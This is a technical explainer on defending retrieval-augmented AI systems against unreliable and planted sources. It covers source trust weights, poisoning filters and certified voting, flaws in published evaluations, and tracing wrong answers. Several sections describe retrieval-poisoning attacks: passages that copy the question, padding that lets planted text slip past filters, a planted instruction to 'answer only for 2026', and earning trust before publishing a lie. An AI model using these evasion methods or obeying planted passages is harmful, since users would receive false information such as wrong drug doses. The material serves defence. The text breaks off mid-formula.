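A source with no record gets a factor of 1, so it has no effect on the answer until somebody has checked it. That is reasonable for an unknown website but too harsh for a new paper in a well-run journal, so a builder can start the paper with the journal's record instead of the two imaginary checks. The imaginary failure also prevents a source with a spotless record from getting an infinite factor, which no amount of contrary evidence could overturn.

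A source's accuracy should be estimated from a random sample of its claims on the subject at hand. If staff check only claims that look suspicious, every source will seem worse than it is. The sample should stay within the subject because a newspaper's record on local politics is weak evidence about its medical coverage. If a source has committed fraud, the system should discard its earlier record and start again from a low estimate. A laboratory that invented one dataset in twenty should not be rated 95% accurate, because the checks on the other nineteen may have missed something.

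### Is a paper suspect if it cites retracted work?

Checking a paper's claims takes a lot of work, and looking at what it cites is easier. Some screening tools already flag papers that cite retracted work. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* tested whether such papers are more likely to be retracted later, using 10.5 million biomedical papers published from 2015 to 2023. Mohasel Arjomandi counted each paper's references to work that had been retracted as of January 2024 and, without updating those counts, checked which papers journals retracted between February 2024 and October 2026.

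| References to retracted papers | Retracted later, all papers | Retracted later, without reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035% | 0.036% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.35% |
| 2 | 0.51% | 0.79% |
| 3–4 | 0.83% | 1.52% |
| 5 or more | 0.76% | 2.27% |

Among papers from the same journal and year, the odds of later retraction were 2.99 times as high for those that cited retracted work. The association is therefore not just a result of journals sometimes retracting papers in batches and papers in the same journal tending to cite one another. The rate in the middle column levels off because of review articles, which have long reference lists and which journals almost never retract. The analysis without reviews was done after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence.

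Flagging papers that cite retracted work is a poor way to find bad papers, however. Journals later retracted 0.9% of the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references, or 2.2% excluding reviews. Of all the papers later retracted, 84% cited no retracted work.

One retracted reference should change a paper's weight very little. Suppose the system gives a paper *r* = 0.8 and treats later retraction as a sign that the paper was worthless. A 0.27% chance of retraction lowers the paper's factor from 9 to about 8.9. The true share of worthless papers may be much higher, because the follow-up lasted under three years and journals miss many bad papers. Even if it were ten times as high, the factor would only fall to about 8. A system that halved the weight of every flagged paper would penalize about 320 papers for each one that journals went on to retract.

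The flag is more useful for deciding what to check first. The keystone test described earlier can then show whether the paper's argument depends on the retracted work. If it does, the system should discount the affected finding heavily, even if the authors were honest. Otherwise the finding can keep its weight.

A journal's past retraction rate predicts further retractions much better at some times than at others. Mohasel Arjomandi ranked papers by their journal's past retraction rate as of September 2023, just before a wave of mass retractions. Journals later retracted 68 of the top 1,000. When the ranking was repeated as of four months later, after the wave had ended, they retracted only one of the top 1,000. An operator who discounts a journal during a scandal should therefore set a date to review the decision.

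### Passing the weights to the model

A system can apply the weights when it ranks passages, when it writes the prompt, or when it combines answers.

The usual way to account for reliability in ranking is to multiply a passage's similarity score by a reliability score for its type of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) tested this on 120 health documents in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, and precision among the top five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The corpus was tiny, and the test assumed that metadata would reveal the unreliable sources, which a forger would try to prevent. Ranking also doesn't help when every page on a subject is poor, because the best of them still comes first.

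The second option is to put a credibility rating next to each passage in the prompt. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) calls this credibility-aware generation and trains models to use the ratings. A model without this training may not use them properly. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with a hint from a predictor of stated accuracy. A predictor with 25% accuracy does no better than chance on such questions, so its hint should have no effect. Two models, Qwen and Gemma, still moved toward the hinted answer at that accuracy. They did so even when the prompt put the predictor's accuracy at zero, which should have moved them away from it.

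The models also responded too weakly to differences in source accuracy. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift in log-odds by 5.89, but the increase was 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", it still multiplied the odds of the hinted answer by about 1.5 on average, as much as the rule gives a source with *r* = 0.2. A warning beside a hint in a retrieved passage weakened the hint's effect but did not remove it. These models have only two to four billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether large models behave the same way. Until a builder has tested the model in use, the safe way to give a source no weight is to keep it out of the prompt.

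Ordinary software can do the weighing instead. It asks the model what each source states about the question, applies the odds rule to the replies, and gives the model the result to write up. Hwang and colleagues do something close to this. The method works better for questions with short answers, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure, than for questions that need an explanation.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, for a model whose tendency to defer to sources is fixed, the reliability score at which a source becomes worth consulting depends on how well the model would do alone. A source that is right 80% of the time could help a model that is usually wrong about a subject but mislead one that is nearly always right. The same website might therefore be worth including in the prompt for questions about last week's news but not for questions about school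 chemistry.

### What models find convincing by default

A model favors some sources over others even when the builder assigns them no weights. An early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), tested models on real web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. A page's relevance to the question influenced the models much more than its style did, and scientific references did not make a page more convincing.

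Later work found that the name of the source also matters. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting facts about invented people and places, attributed to invented sources. The models generally preferred government bodies to newspapers, newspapers to individuals, and large-circulation newspapers to smaller ones, roughly as a cautious person might. But when a single social media post appeared twice in the prompt, all 13 models favored it over the government source, although the repetition added no evidence.

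When two social media users backed the same claim in two separate tables, the models sided with them over the government source, but they mostly kept to the government source when one table listed both users. A builder can apply this by merging passages that make the same claim into one entry that lists all their sources. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped too little, but extra training of one small model, combined with such a prompt, removed up to 79% of repetition's effect.

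Real publishers' names also sway models. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models articles with the same content but different publishers' names. Some of the resulting preferences were sensible, such as the *New England Journal of Medicine* winning 96% of comparisons on medical papers but 19% on computer vision. Others were inconsistent, with one model preferring Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its name but 53% under its social media handle. Telling the models to disregard the source had little effect. A forger can type any name into a page, so the system should remove publishers' names it hasn't verified and attach the name in its own record.

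Models also give too much credit to text that sounds rigorous. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) had six models estimate a figure from four sources that disagreed. One source sometimes reported a margin of error far too small for its sample, a range of 0.06 percentage points from 2,400 cases. The models nearly always spotted the problem when shown that claim alone. When they read it among the other sources, the impossible margins increased the source's influence by about 74% as much as valid ones did.

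Prompts that listed the exact checks to make lowered some models' trust in the impossible figures, but also in valid ones. Claude Opus 4.5's trust in the impossible figures fell twice as much as its trust in the valid ones, so the prompt helped somewhat. Newer models may do better, but a model's impression of a passage is still a poor basis for *r*. A builder should run arithmetic checks in ordinary code before combining the sources.

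### Curated collections and the open web

The simplest weighting scheme gives full weight to an approved collection and none to anything else, but it can leave more questions unanswered. In the Icelandic study described at the start, experts flagged a source in 35% of answers from the open web. Einarsson and colleagues also found that the web version addressed the question in 91.5% of evaluations, compared with 48.5% for the curated version. Of 179 questions that experts reviewed in both versions, 82 were answered only by the web version and 8 only by the curated version.

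When the curated system failed, it usually responded that its material didn't cover the question, which is an acceptable failure. When it did answer, experts judged 87% of its answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% for the web version. The two versions answered different sets of questions, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it implies that the curated corpus mainly needed more and newer articles.

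If a list of trusted websites is meant to be binding, the search software has to enforce it, because asking the model to prefer those sites has only a weak effect. In a separate test, putting such a list in the prompt raised those sites' share of citations from 12% to 21%. The live system never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most used news source, in 287 web answers, but a near-identical setup cited it 50 times. So a test of which sources a system cites may not hold after a small change.

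For most services, it makes sense to search the curated collection first and turn to the web only when the collection has no answer. The service should then tell the user that the reply relies on unvetted pages, and give those pages the low starting weight of unchecked sources. A service that provides information on medical doses might reasonably search only the curated collection and accept more unanswered questions.

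### Objections to trust scores

An attacker could earn a factor of nearly 9 by publishing 200 accurate articles, which a language model can write in an afternoon, and then publish one lie. The operator can make this harder by counting only claims that an unreliable source would probably have got wrong, which excludes easy facts such as Paris being in France. A site should lose its record when its owner changes. The operator can also cap the factor. With a cap of 9, no single source can raise the probability of a claim from 10% to more than 50%. To go higher, the attacker needs a second source that looks independent.

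Scores also favor established publishers, which have long records. A new publisher starts at a factor of 1 and gets few checks because the system rarely uses it. Large sources aren't necessarily accurate, as the most-copied bookstores showed. Schuster and colleagues add that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that on some subjects a marginalized individual may be more credible than an official body. An operator can reduce the bias by reserving some of its checks for sources with short records. Whoever maintains an approved list still has editorial power, and Einarsson and colleagues consider this an uncomfortable position for a public body. They suggest showing readers where answers come from and letting them choose which domains to search.

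The most serious worry about weighting is that it will suppress a source that is right when the majority is wrong. Methods that score sources by agreement do this directly, because they lower an accurate source's score each time the majority is wrong. The odds rule avoids this if the system counts copies as a single source. Suppose three pages with *r* = 0.8 copy one another and assert a claim that started at 10%, while one independent source of the same quality denies it. Counted once, the assertion multiplies the odds by 9, the denial divides them by 9, and the probability stays at 10%. If the system mistakes the copies for independent sources, it gives the claim a probability of 90% despite the denial.

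Scientific papers can agree misleadingly even when none has copied another, because journals prefer positive results. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) notes that psychology papers present roughly 92% of their hypotheses as successful, while a replication project replicated only 36% of 100 studies. These figures are rough, and Chauhan's further estimate that AI research systems could double such distortions rests on assumed multipliers, but the direction of the bias is clear enough. When failed studies stay unpublished, *a* is high for every positive paper in the field, and ten papers that agree are much weaker evidence than ten independent tests.

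A system can't recover unpublished studies, but it can search specifically for failed replications and report a disagreement instead of only the winning answer. If one sound trial contradicts four others, a doctor should see both results and how many separate datasets support each.

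## Screening out planted passages before the model reads them

Source weights do little against a planted page on a site that nobody has checked, or a false file uploaded through a trusted employee's account. A filter can still block suspicious retrieved passages before they enter the prompt. Some filters judge each passage on its own by how odd its text is. Others compare the passages and block those that are too similar to each other or that disagree with the rest.

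A filter's miss rate is the share of planted passages it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of good passages it blocks. Most filters give each passage a suspicion score and block everything above a threshold, so a lower threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false-positive rate. The operating point is the threshold the operator uses and the two error rates that result.

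### Scoring unusual text

A common suspicion score is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Bigr)$$

Here *x_i* is the *i*-th of the passage's *N* words (strictly, pieces of words), and *p* is the probability a small language model assigns to that word given the words before it. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting each word was, on average, about as hard as picking from 20 equally likely words. To set a threshold, an operator scores a sample of good passages and blocks any passage that scores above, say, the sample's 99th percentile.

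Perplexity filters can catch the garbled strings that some attacks add to make a passage easier to retrieve, but they work badly on false text from a language model, because that text reads smoothly. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, found that the perplexity scores of planted and good passages overlap considerably. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that a perplexity filter missed all the planted passages released with PoisonedRAG. The same kind of filter caught 94% of planted passages in a medical corpus, but Kumar and Sahaym had generated those from a template with more detectable wording.

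RAGuard, a filter by Cheng and colleagues, compares the perplexity of different parts of a passage and checks whether the passage is unusually similar to the question. PoisonedRAG's code puts a copy of the user's question at the start of every planted passage, which both checks can detect.

### Looking for passages that are too alike

An attacker who plants five passages for one question usually writes five versions of the same false story, so their vectors lie close together. To find them, TrustRAG's first stage sorts the retrieved passages into two groups with k-means, which assigns each passage to the nearer of two group centers and moves the centers until the groups stop changing. The system drops a group only if its passages are unusually close together and share much of their wording. The wording check protects a group of several good passages and one planted one, because their wording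 differs more.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with a small Llama model on Natural Questions. When two in five retrieved passages were planted, the first stage cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 93% without a defense to 2%. When one in five was planted, the rate fell only from 73% to 50%, because a single planted passage has no others to cluster with.

A second stage is meant to deal with that case. The model writes down what it already knows about the question, compares this with the passages, and discards what it judges to be wrong or irrelevant. It then answers from its own knowledge or the remaining passages, whichever seems more reliable. With both stages, a single planted passage succeeded 9% of the time on questions of which the model could answer 70% without retrieval. On HotpotQA, where it could answer only 38% without retrieval, 18% of the attacks succeeded. So the second stage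 will probably help less with questions about recent events or private files. The full system takes about twice as long as ordinary RAG.

*GuardRAG* (2026) also drops suspicious clusters, after fetching extra passages and removing duplicates. It needs no additional calls to a language model, but it has a similar weakness when the system retrieves only a few planted passages. It can also mistake close agreement among good passages for a coordinated attack, which might happen with ten news reports of one announcement.

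### Finding the largest set that agrees

A planted passage has to support a different answer from the good ones, or it would achieve nothing. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use this to pick out the passages to keep:

1. The model answers the question from each passage alone. If a passage doesn't help, the model replies "I don't know" and the system sets the passage aside.
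2. A second model compares every pair of answers and estimates the probability that they contradict each other.
3. Software draws a graph with one point per passage and a line between any two whose answers probably contradict.
4. It finds the largest set of points with no lines between them. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
5. The model answers the question again from the passages in that set.

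Ten passages have 1,024 possible subsets, so the software can try them all. For 50 passages, it instead draws 20 small samples, favoring passages near the top of the ranking, and compares the answers generated from each sample.

Shen and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, using one passage with planted instructions. When that passage ranked first, accuracy was 31.2% without the method and 59.6% with it. When there was no attack, the method barely lowered accuracy, from 66.6% to 66.0%.

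They also prove that the chance of a planted passage entering the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows, under three conditions. The first is that at most a fifth of the passages are planted. The second is that the contradiction model's probability of wrongly flagging a conflict between two good answers is less than μ/*m*, where *m* is the number of good passages and μ is below one half. This limit is about 6% with eight good passages and about 1% with forty, so the requirement gets stricter as the system retrieves more. The third is that the model misses no more than roughly a third of the real conflicts between good and planted answers.

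The limit on false conflicts may be hard to meet in practice. For the eye clinic's patient, one good passage might attribute pink eyelids to an allergy and another to an infection. Both are possible causes, but a model comparing the two answers could easily classify them as contradictory.

### Answering from each passage alone, then voting

RobustRAG also has the model read each passage separately, but it combines the resulting answers instead of choosing which passages to read together. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain its guarantee in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* using simple voting, which works when the possible answers are fixed in advance.

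Suppose the question is whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and the system retrieves ten passages. Eight lead the model to answer yes, one leads it to answer no, and one doesn't settle the question. An attacker does the most damage by replacing passages that support yes with passages that support no, because each replacement takes one vote from yes and adds one to no.

| Passages replaced | Yes | No | Result |
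|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | No |

In general, if the winner has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, the result survives *t* replacements as long as *a* − *t* > *b* + *t*, or

$$t < \frac{a-b}{2}$$

which is 3.5 here. What the planted passages say makes no difference, because each one controls a single vote. The same inequality works in reverse for a live system that may already be under attack. If it sees a vote of 8 to 1 and no more than three of the passages are planted, the answer would have been yes without them too.

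Most questions don't have fixed answers, and a simple count would treat "Everest" and "Mount Everest" as different answers. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that appear often enough. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords without seeing any passage. To certify the result, the software sorts the keywords by count. Common keywords will be kept whatever the attacker does, and rare ones can't reach the threshold even with the attacker's help. For the keywords in between, the software generates the answer that each possible combination would produce and takes the worst. If more than about 15 keywords fall in between, it certifies nothing.

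For longer answers, a second version combines the passages one word at a time. It adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word based on each passage separately, then chooses the word with the highest total. If that word's lead over the runner-up is too small, it uses the word the model would have chosen without any passages.

Xiang and colleagues report that RobustRAG cut the success rate of attacks from over 90% to about 10%. But in Zhou and colleagues' timings, it needed 11 model calls per question and took about 12 times as long as ordinary RAG. It also loses information. In Shen and colleagues' tests with a small Llama model, a judge scored its biographies at 56 out of 100, compared with 73 for ordinary RAG. Questions that combine facts from different passages are another problem. If one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace,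 neither passage alone is enough to work out where the film's director was born.

### What a certified bound assumes

On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG was right 71% of the time without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 38%. This means that for 38% of the questions, even an attacker who knew everything about the system could not make the answer wrong by planting text in up to a set number of passages. This is much stronger evidence than a test against a few known attacks. But the guarantee holds only up to that number, and Xiang and colleagues concentrate on one planted passage in ten, while PoisonedRAG plants five.

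The bound also requires useful good passages to outnumber planted ones. That is reasonable to assume for a well-covered subject on a good search engine. The assumption fails in a data void. For a question about bixonimania, for example, the hoax papers and the pages that repeat them could easily be the majority.

Researchers calculate certified accuracy on test questions whose right answers they know. This figure does not certify the answer to a new user's question, although an operator can still check the margin of the vote on that question. The certificate covers only the effect of adding or replacing passages, not whether the original passages were true. If ten papers all rely on one fabricated trial, the wrong answer wins 10 to 0, the largest possible margin. Voting therefore offers little protection against retracted research.

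### Newer defenses

Several 2026 defenses combine these ideas or replace the vote with geometry. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, put three checks in a row:

- The system converts the retrieved passages to vectors again with a different encoder from the one that fetched them, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest.
- It drops any passage whose opening words closely match the question.
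- A language model answers the question from memory and compares its answer with what each passage claims. It drops a passage only for a strong contradiction with no sign of a legitimate update, and keeps any that it can't judge.

The slow third check runs by default only when the first two disagree. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. When the attacker paraphrased the question instead of copying it, the rate on Natural Questions was 32%. Running the third check every time lowered that to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. Bin Munir and colleagues have not tested an attacker who knows which second encoder the system uses.

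Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, measure how each passage changes the internal state of a separate open model. They run that model on the question alone and then on the question with each passage, and record the difference as a vector. After removing what all the differences have in common, they find the geometric median, the point *c* with the smallest total distance to the vectors *z_i*:

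$$c = \arg\min_x \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert x - z_i \rVert$$

A few extreme vectors can shift an average a long way, but they can't shift the geometric median far while they are a minority. The system treats passages as outliers if their vectors point away from the median or have few close neighbors. It passes at most half of the retrieved passages, rounded up, to the model.

Quan and colleagues prove that this selects only good passages if fewer than half are planted, the good ones cluster together, and every planted one lies far enough from them. The last condition is doubtful, because a passage that names Hugh Grant instead of Greg Wise may differ from a true one by only two words, which may not move its vector far. They acknowledge that the condition won't hold for every false document. They report low attack success even when the attacker knows the method, as long as the attacker can't query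 the separate model.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) combines the retrieved passages in a way that puts a certified upper bound on how far planted text can shift their overall meaning. This is useful but doesn't bound error, because a small shift in meaning could still change a dose. The paper also sensibly argues that a defense should minimize attack success only while keeping accuracy above a stated level, since a system that refuses every question has an attack success rate of zero.

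### An evaluation of the evaluations

Most of these success rates may be too optimistic, because the planted passages in published tests are often easy to recognize for reasons unrelated to their false content. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defenses. In eight, the planted passages verifiably contained the target question word for word. In five others, the passages had a length or repetition cue instead, such as one false fragment repeated up to ten times. In two, the passages had none of these cues, and for the other six the published material was not enough to tell. Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate at the operating point.

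Kumar and Sahaym tested how much the copied question mattered by deleting it from PoisonedRAG's passages and changing nothing else. The retriever still found 93% of the passages. The table gives the miss rate and then the false-positive rate, with five planted passages per question and ten candidates to screen.

| Filter | Question included | Question deleted | Medical corpus, question included |
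|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% / 0.5% | 100% / 0.5% | 6.2% / 0% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% / 6.5% | 76.3% / 6.1% | 0% / 11.5% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% / 14.9% | 7.0% / 15.3% | 0% / 1.4% |
| Contradiction graph | 93.5% / 45.8% | 86.6% / 38.8% | 100% / 18.5% |
| Search for the exact question | 0% / 2.5% | 88.2% / 2.3% | 0% / 0.5% |
| Word count only | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The last two rows each use one simple clue and are not real defenses, yet they match or beat the published filters wherever that clue is present. The contradiction graph probably does badly because five in ten passages are planted, far more than the one fifth its proof allows. Kumar and Sahaym also used their own version of the graph, with a small contradiction model.

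TrustRAG still works after the deletion because it looks for similar passages, and PoisonedRAG still supplies five of them. But when Kumar and Sahaym ran the released TrustRAG code on the top five passages, all five were planted for 86 of 100 questions, and the filter removed every passage for 84. That prevents the false answer but doesn't help the user. In a financial corpus, TrustRAG's first stage blocked 66.5% of the good passages. There is also some doubt about TrustRAG's published results, because Zhou and colleagues write that they removed the question from the planted passages, but Kumar and Sahaym found that the released attack code puts it in.

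In the medical corpus, the planted passages were about 42 words long and the genuine ones were much longer. Kumar and Sahaym padded the planted passages to normal length with incoherent, shuffled words. The padding raised the miss rate from 0% to 82.7% for TrustRAG's first stage, and from 0% to 98.6% for a filter they had trained themselves.

The results from their own filter also explain the study's title. Many researchers who test detectors report AUROC, the chance that a random planted passage gets a more suspicious score than a random good one. After the padding, the filter's AUROC was still 95.3%, but nearly all the planted passages scored below the fixed threshold, so the filter let them through. Moving the threshold until it blocked 5% of good passages reduced the miss rate to 32.1%, but an operator who didn't know about the padding would have no reason to move it. When Kumar and Sahaym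 removed both the copied question and the length difference, AUROC fell to 50.3%, about the same as guessing, and no threshold could have helped.

The study has substantial limits, which Kumar and Sahaym set out themselves:

- It covers four corpora of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, with 40 test questions for each combination of corpus and attack, one retriever and no reranker.
- Three of the four corpora use planted text from templates, and most of the published filters ran only as re-implementations. An error in one of these produced wrong figures in an earlier draft.
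- Two simple measures, how often the question appears and how far the passage lengths overlap, are meant to predict which corpora make filters look perfect. For individual combinations of corpus, attack and filter, they pointed the wrong way in 40 of 90 cases.
- The only attacker who adapted to a defense adapted to Kumar and Sahaym's own filter, and got 97.7% of its documents past it. The other filters might do worse against attackers who targeted them.
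- No test checked whether a filter can tell planted text from a legitimate correction.

These limits make the exact percentages uncertain, but the deletion test still counts against the earlier evaluations because it used the original attackers' text and changed only one thing. A builder who reads that a filter detects planted passages almost perfectly should ask whether those passages contained the question, how their length compared with that of the good ones, and how many good passages the filter blocked at the threshold it would use in practice.

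A defense can reduce the number of successful attacks overall while causing some that would otherwise have failed. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) separates the attacker's answers that a defense prevents from those it introduces. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 questions out of 100. A defense that prevents 30 of these successes and introduces 10 others leaves 20, the same as one that prevents 20 and introduces none. But the first defense gives 10 users a false answer they would not otherwise have received, perhaps because it blocked the good passages that had outweighed a planted one. Researchers can detect this difference only by comparing answers question by question.

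Nearly all of this work assumes that attackers target a fixed list of questions. Xu and colleagues found that only 2 of 56 defense studies deal with broader targets, compared with almost half of the attack studies.

### Choosing a threshold

A threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose admitting a planted passage is ρ times as harmful as blocking a good one, and the passage is planted with probability *p*. Admitting it has an expected cost of ρ*p*, and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Blocking is better when ρ*p* > 1 − *p*, which gives

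$$p > \frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the system should block any passage that is more likely than not to be planted. With ρ = 9, it should block any passage with at least a 10% chance of being planted, and with ρ = 99, at least a 1% chance. Kumar and Sahaym use this rule, which comes from earlier work on classification. In 12 of 26 combinations of corpus and attack, their filter's scores were so close to 0 or 1 that three different thresholds gave identical decisions.

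The rule needs a real probability, and a suspicion score of 0.9 is not necessarily a 90% probability. It also depends on how common planted passages are. Suppose one retrieved passage in 10,000 is planted, which is what an operator would see if attackers targeted one question in 1,000 and got one passage into the top ten. A filter detects 95% of planted passages and has a false-positive rate of 5%. Among a million passages:

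| | Planted | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Blocked | 95 | 49,995 |
| Admitted | 5 | 949,905 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms, about 0.2%, are correct. By the rule above, blocking on an alarm makes sense only if admitting a planted passage is at least 526 times as harmful as losing a good one. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500.

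Published tests can't establish a false-alarm rate that low. In Kumar and Sahaym's study, several filters set their thresholds using 200 or fewer good passages, and even a filter with no false alarms among 200 could plausibly have a true false-alarm rate of 1.5%. Tests also contain far more planted text than normal traffic does. In that study, planted passages made up 9% to 75% of the candidates. At 9%, about 65% of the alarms from the filter in the example would be correct.

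A ratio of 526 is defensible for some uses. If nine other passages give the right dose of a drug, losing the tenth does almost no harm, while a planted dose could kill someone. But when the blocked passage is the only good one on the question, the user gets no answer, or gets one from whatever planted text remains. The system should therefore use a less strict threshold when few passages are left. Before blocking a flagged document completely, it can also check the document's origin, or discount it so that no answer rests on it alone. If the system blocked every flagged passage, a false-positive rate of 5% would remove at least one good passage from about 40% of questions that have ten.

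### When the minority is right

Defenses based on agreement assume that the majority of passages are right. Suppose a journal has just retracted a trial of a blood-pressure drug. A user asks about the drug, and the system retrieves the retraction notice along with nine older papers that cite the trial as good evidence. The notice is the most important passage, but most of the defenses above would suppress it.

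RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG may discard the notice before they compare any answers. The notice withdraws support for a claim without stating the opposite, so the correct answer from the notice alone is "I don't know", and both systems set such answers aside. If the model answers "no" instead, the vote is 9 to 1, and the outdated answer could still win even if three passages were replaced. A contradiction graph would keep the nine papers over the notice. RAGSentinel passes on at most five of the ten passages and would probably treat the notice as an outlier. TrustRAG's second stage compares the passages with what the model learned in training, which includes only the old result if the model was trained before this morning.

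TRIS makes an exception for contradictions that come with evidence of a legitimate update. That would help real notices get through the filter, but also the forged corrections described earlier. A good forgery can have the same wording as a real notice, so a filter that looks only at the text can't reliably tell them apart.

The system should therefore handle retractions before it runs any of these filters. It should remove the retracted trial and merge the papers that repeat its result into one source. If the nine papers have no other evidence, they will no longer outnumber the notice. A retraction or correction notice should skip the consensus filter, but only once the system has confirmed it with the publisher or a retraction database. An attacker who takes over a journal's website could still get a false notice past the filter, but that is much harder than publishing a web page.

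Many true minority reports have no register to support them, such as the first warning of a drug's side effect or a local newspaper's account of an event that others got wrong. If the operator can identify the source, the system should keep the report and mention the disagreement in its answer. If not, the system can block the passage but should log it with the reason. If the log shows several blocked passages from unrelated sources making the same claim, the operator has reason to investigate and can restore them if the claim is right.

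## Tracing a wrong answer to the source that caused it

Some corrupted sources will get past every check, and the operator may first hear of one from a user who reports a wrong answer. Suppose the eye clinic's system tells a patient to use up to twelve drops a day of a medicine whose limit is four. To find the source, the operator should:

1. Confirm the correct limit from a source outside the corpus.
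2. Recover the passages that the model received.
3. Ask the model the same question without any passages, to see whether the error comes from its training.
4. Rerun the question with passages removed, one at a time and in groups.
5. Rank the suspects and have a person read the likeliest ones.
6. Search the corpus for other documents with the same origin.

The first step matters because tracing methods look for the source of any reported answer, so if the answer was correct, they will point to good documents. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) warns that an attacker could file false reports to get good documents deleted, and recommends that a person check each case.

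### What the log has to contain

For each answer, *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) logs the question, the output, the document identifiers, the boundaries of each passage and the exact text that went into the prompt. Identifiers alone are not enough, because a web page may have changed since the system read it. The operator should also log the model's version and settings, since a newer model may not repeat the error.

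With this log, the operator can test whether the passages contributed to the error. If the model gives the same wrong answer without them, its training is the likelier cause. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tried this on 100 errors per dataset from unpoisoned systems, and the test correctly identified 97% of them. The test is less informative when a planted page repeats a common misconception, because the model may give the false answer even without the page.

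### Why a citation does not prove the cause

The cited passage is the obvious place to start when tracing a wrong answer, but it may not have caused the error. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model can answer from its training and then add a plausible citation. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also influenced the model to make it.

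Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model can be led to cite a passage that its answer did not come from. A small Qwen model answered questions from five passages. The researchers then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

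The citation moved in this way for 9% to 15% of statements on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. Rates were similar for three models that developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers. Wallat and colleagues had reported rates of up to 57%, but for a different model and only among answers that repeated the planted words. Both tests measure how easily matching words attract a citation, so neither directly measures how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary use.

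Asking the model which passages it used is not reliable either. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this on wrong answers caused by PoisonedRAG, and the model's explanations left out 17% to 33% of the planted passages.

### Two passages that back each other up

A removal test gives more direct evidence. The operator removes a passage from the logged prompt, leaves the rest unchanged and asks the question again. Because a model's answers can vary between runs, each version of the prompt needs several runs.

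Removing passages only one at a time can miss the cause. Suppose the clinic's prompt contained five passages. A and B are planted, and both state that the manufacturer has raised the limit to twelve drops. C is genuine and gives the limit as four, and D and E don't mention it. The model answers twelve whenever the prompt contains at least one planted passage, so removing only A or only B doesn't change the answer.

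| Passages in the prompt | Answer |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | Twelve |
| B, C, D, E | Twelve |
| A, C, D, E | Twelve |
| A, B, D, E | Twelve |
| A, B, C, E | Twelve |
| A, B, C, D | Twelve |
| C, D, E | Four |

Removing any one passage leaves the answer unchanged, so a test that removes only one at a time would not identify any of the five as the cause. Removing A and B together restores the correct answer. Five passages have only 10 possible pairs, but an attacker may have planted three or more passages, so testing pairs may not be enough. Grouping the passages that make the same claim and removing each group together is quicker than testing every combination.

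The operator can also give the model each passage on its own. Here A and B would each produce the wrong answer. This test fails when an attack needs two passages. In an example from Zhang, Xin and colleagues, one passage lists Tim Cook as Apple's CEO in 2024 and Sam Altman in 2026, and gives the current year as 2024. The other contains an instruction to answer only for 2026. Neither produces the false answer alone, but removing either one prevents it. Each test therefore catches cases the other misses, and running both on a five-passage prompt takes only ten versions of the prompt.

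To rank suspects, an operator can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Let *v(S)* be 1 if the set of passages *S* produces the wrong answer and 0 if it doesn't. With *n* passages in the set *N*, the share of passage *i* is

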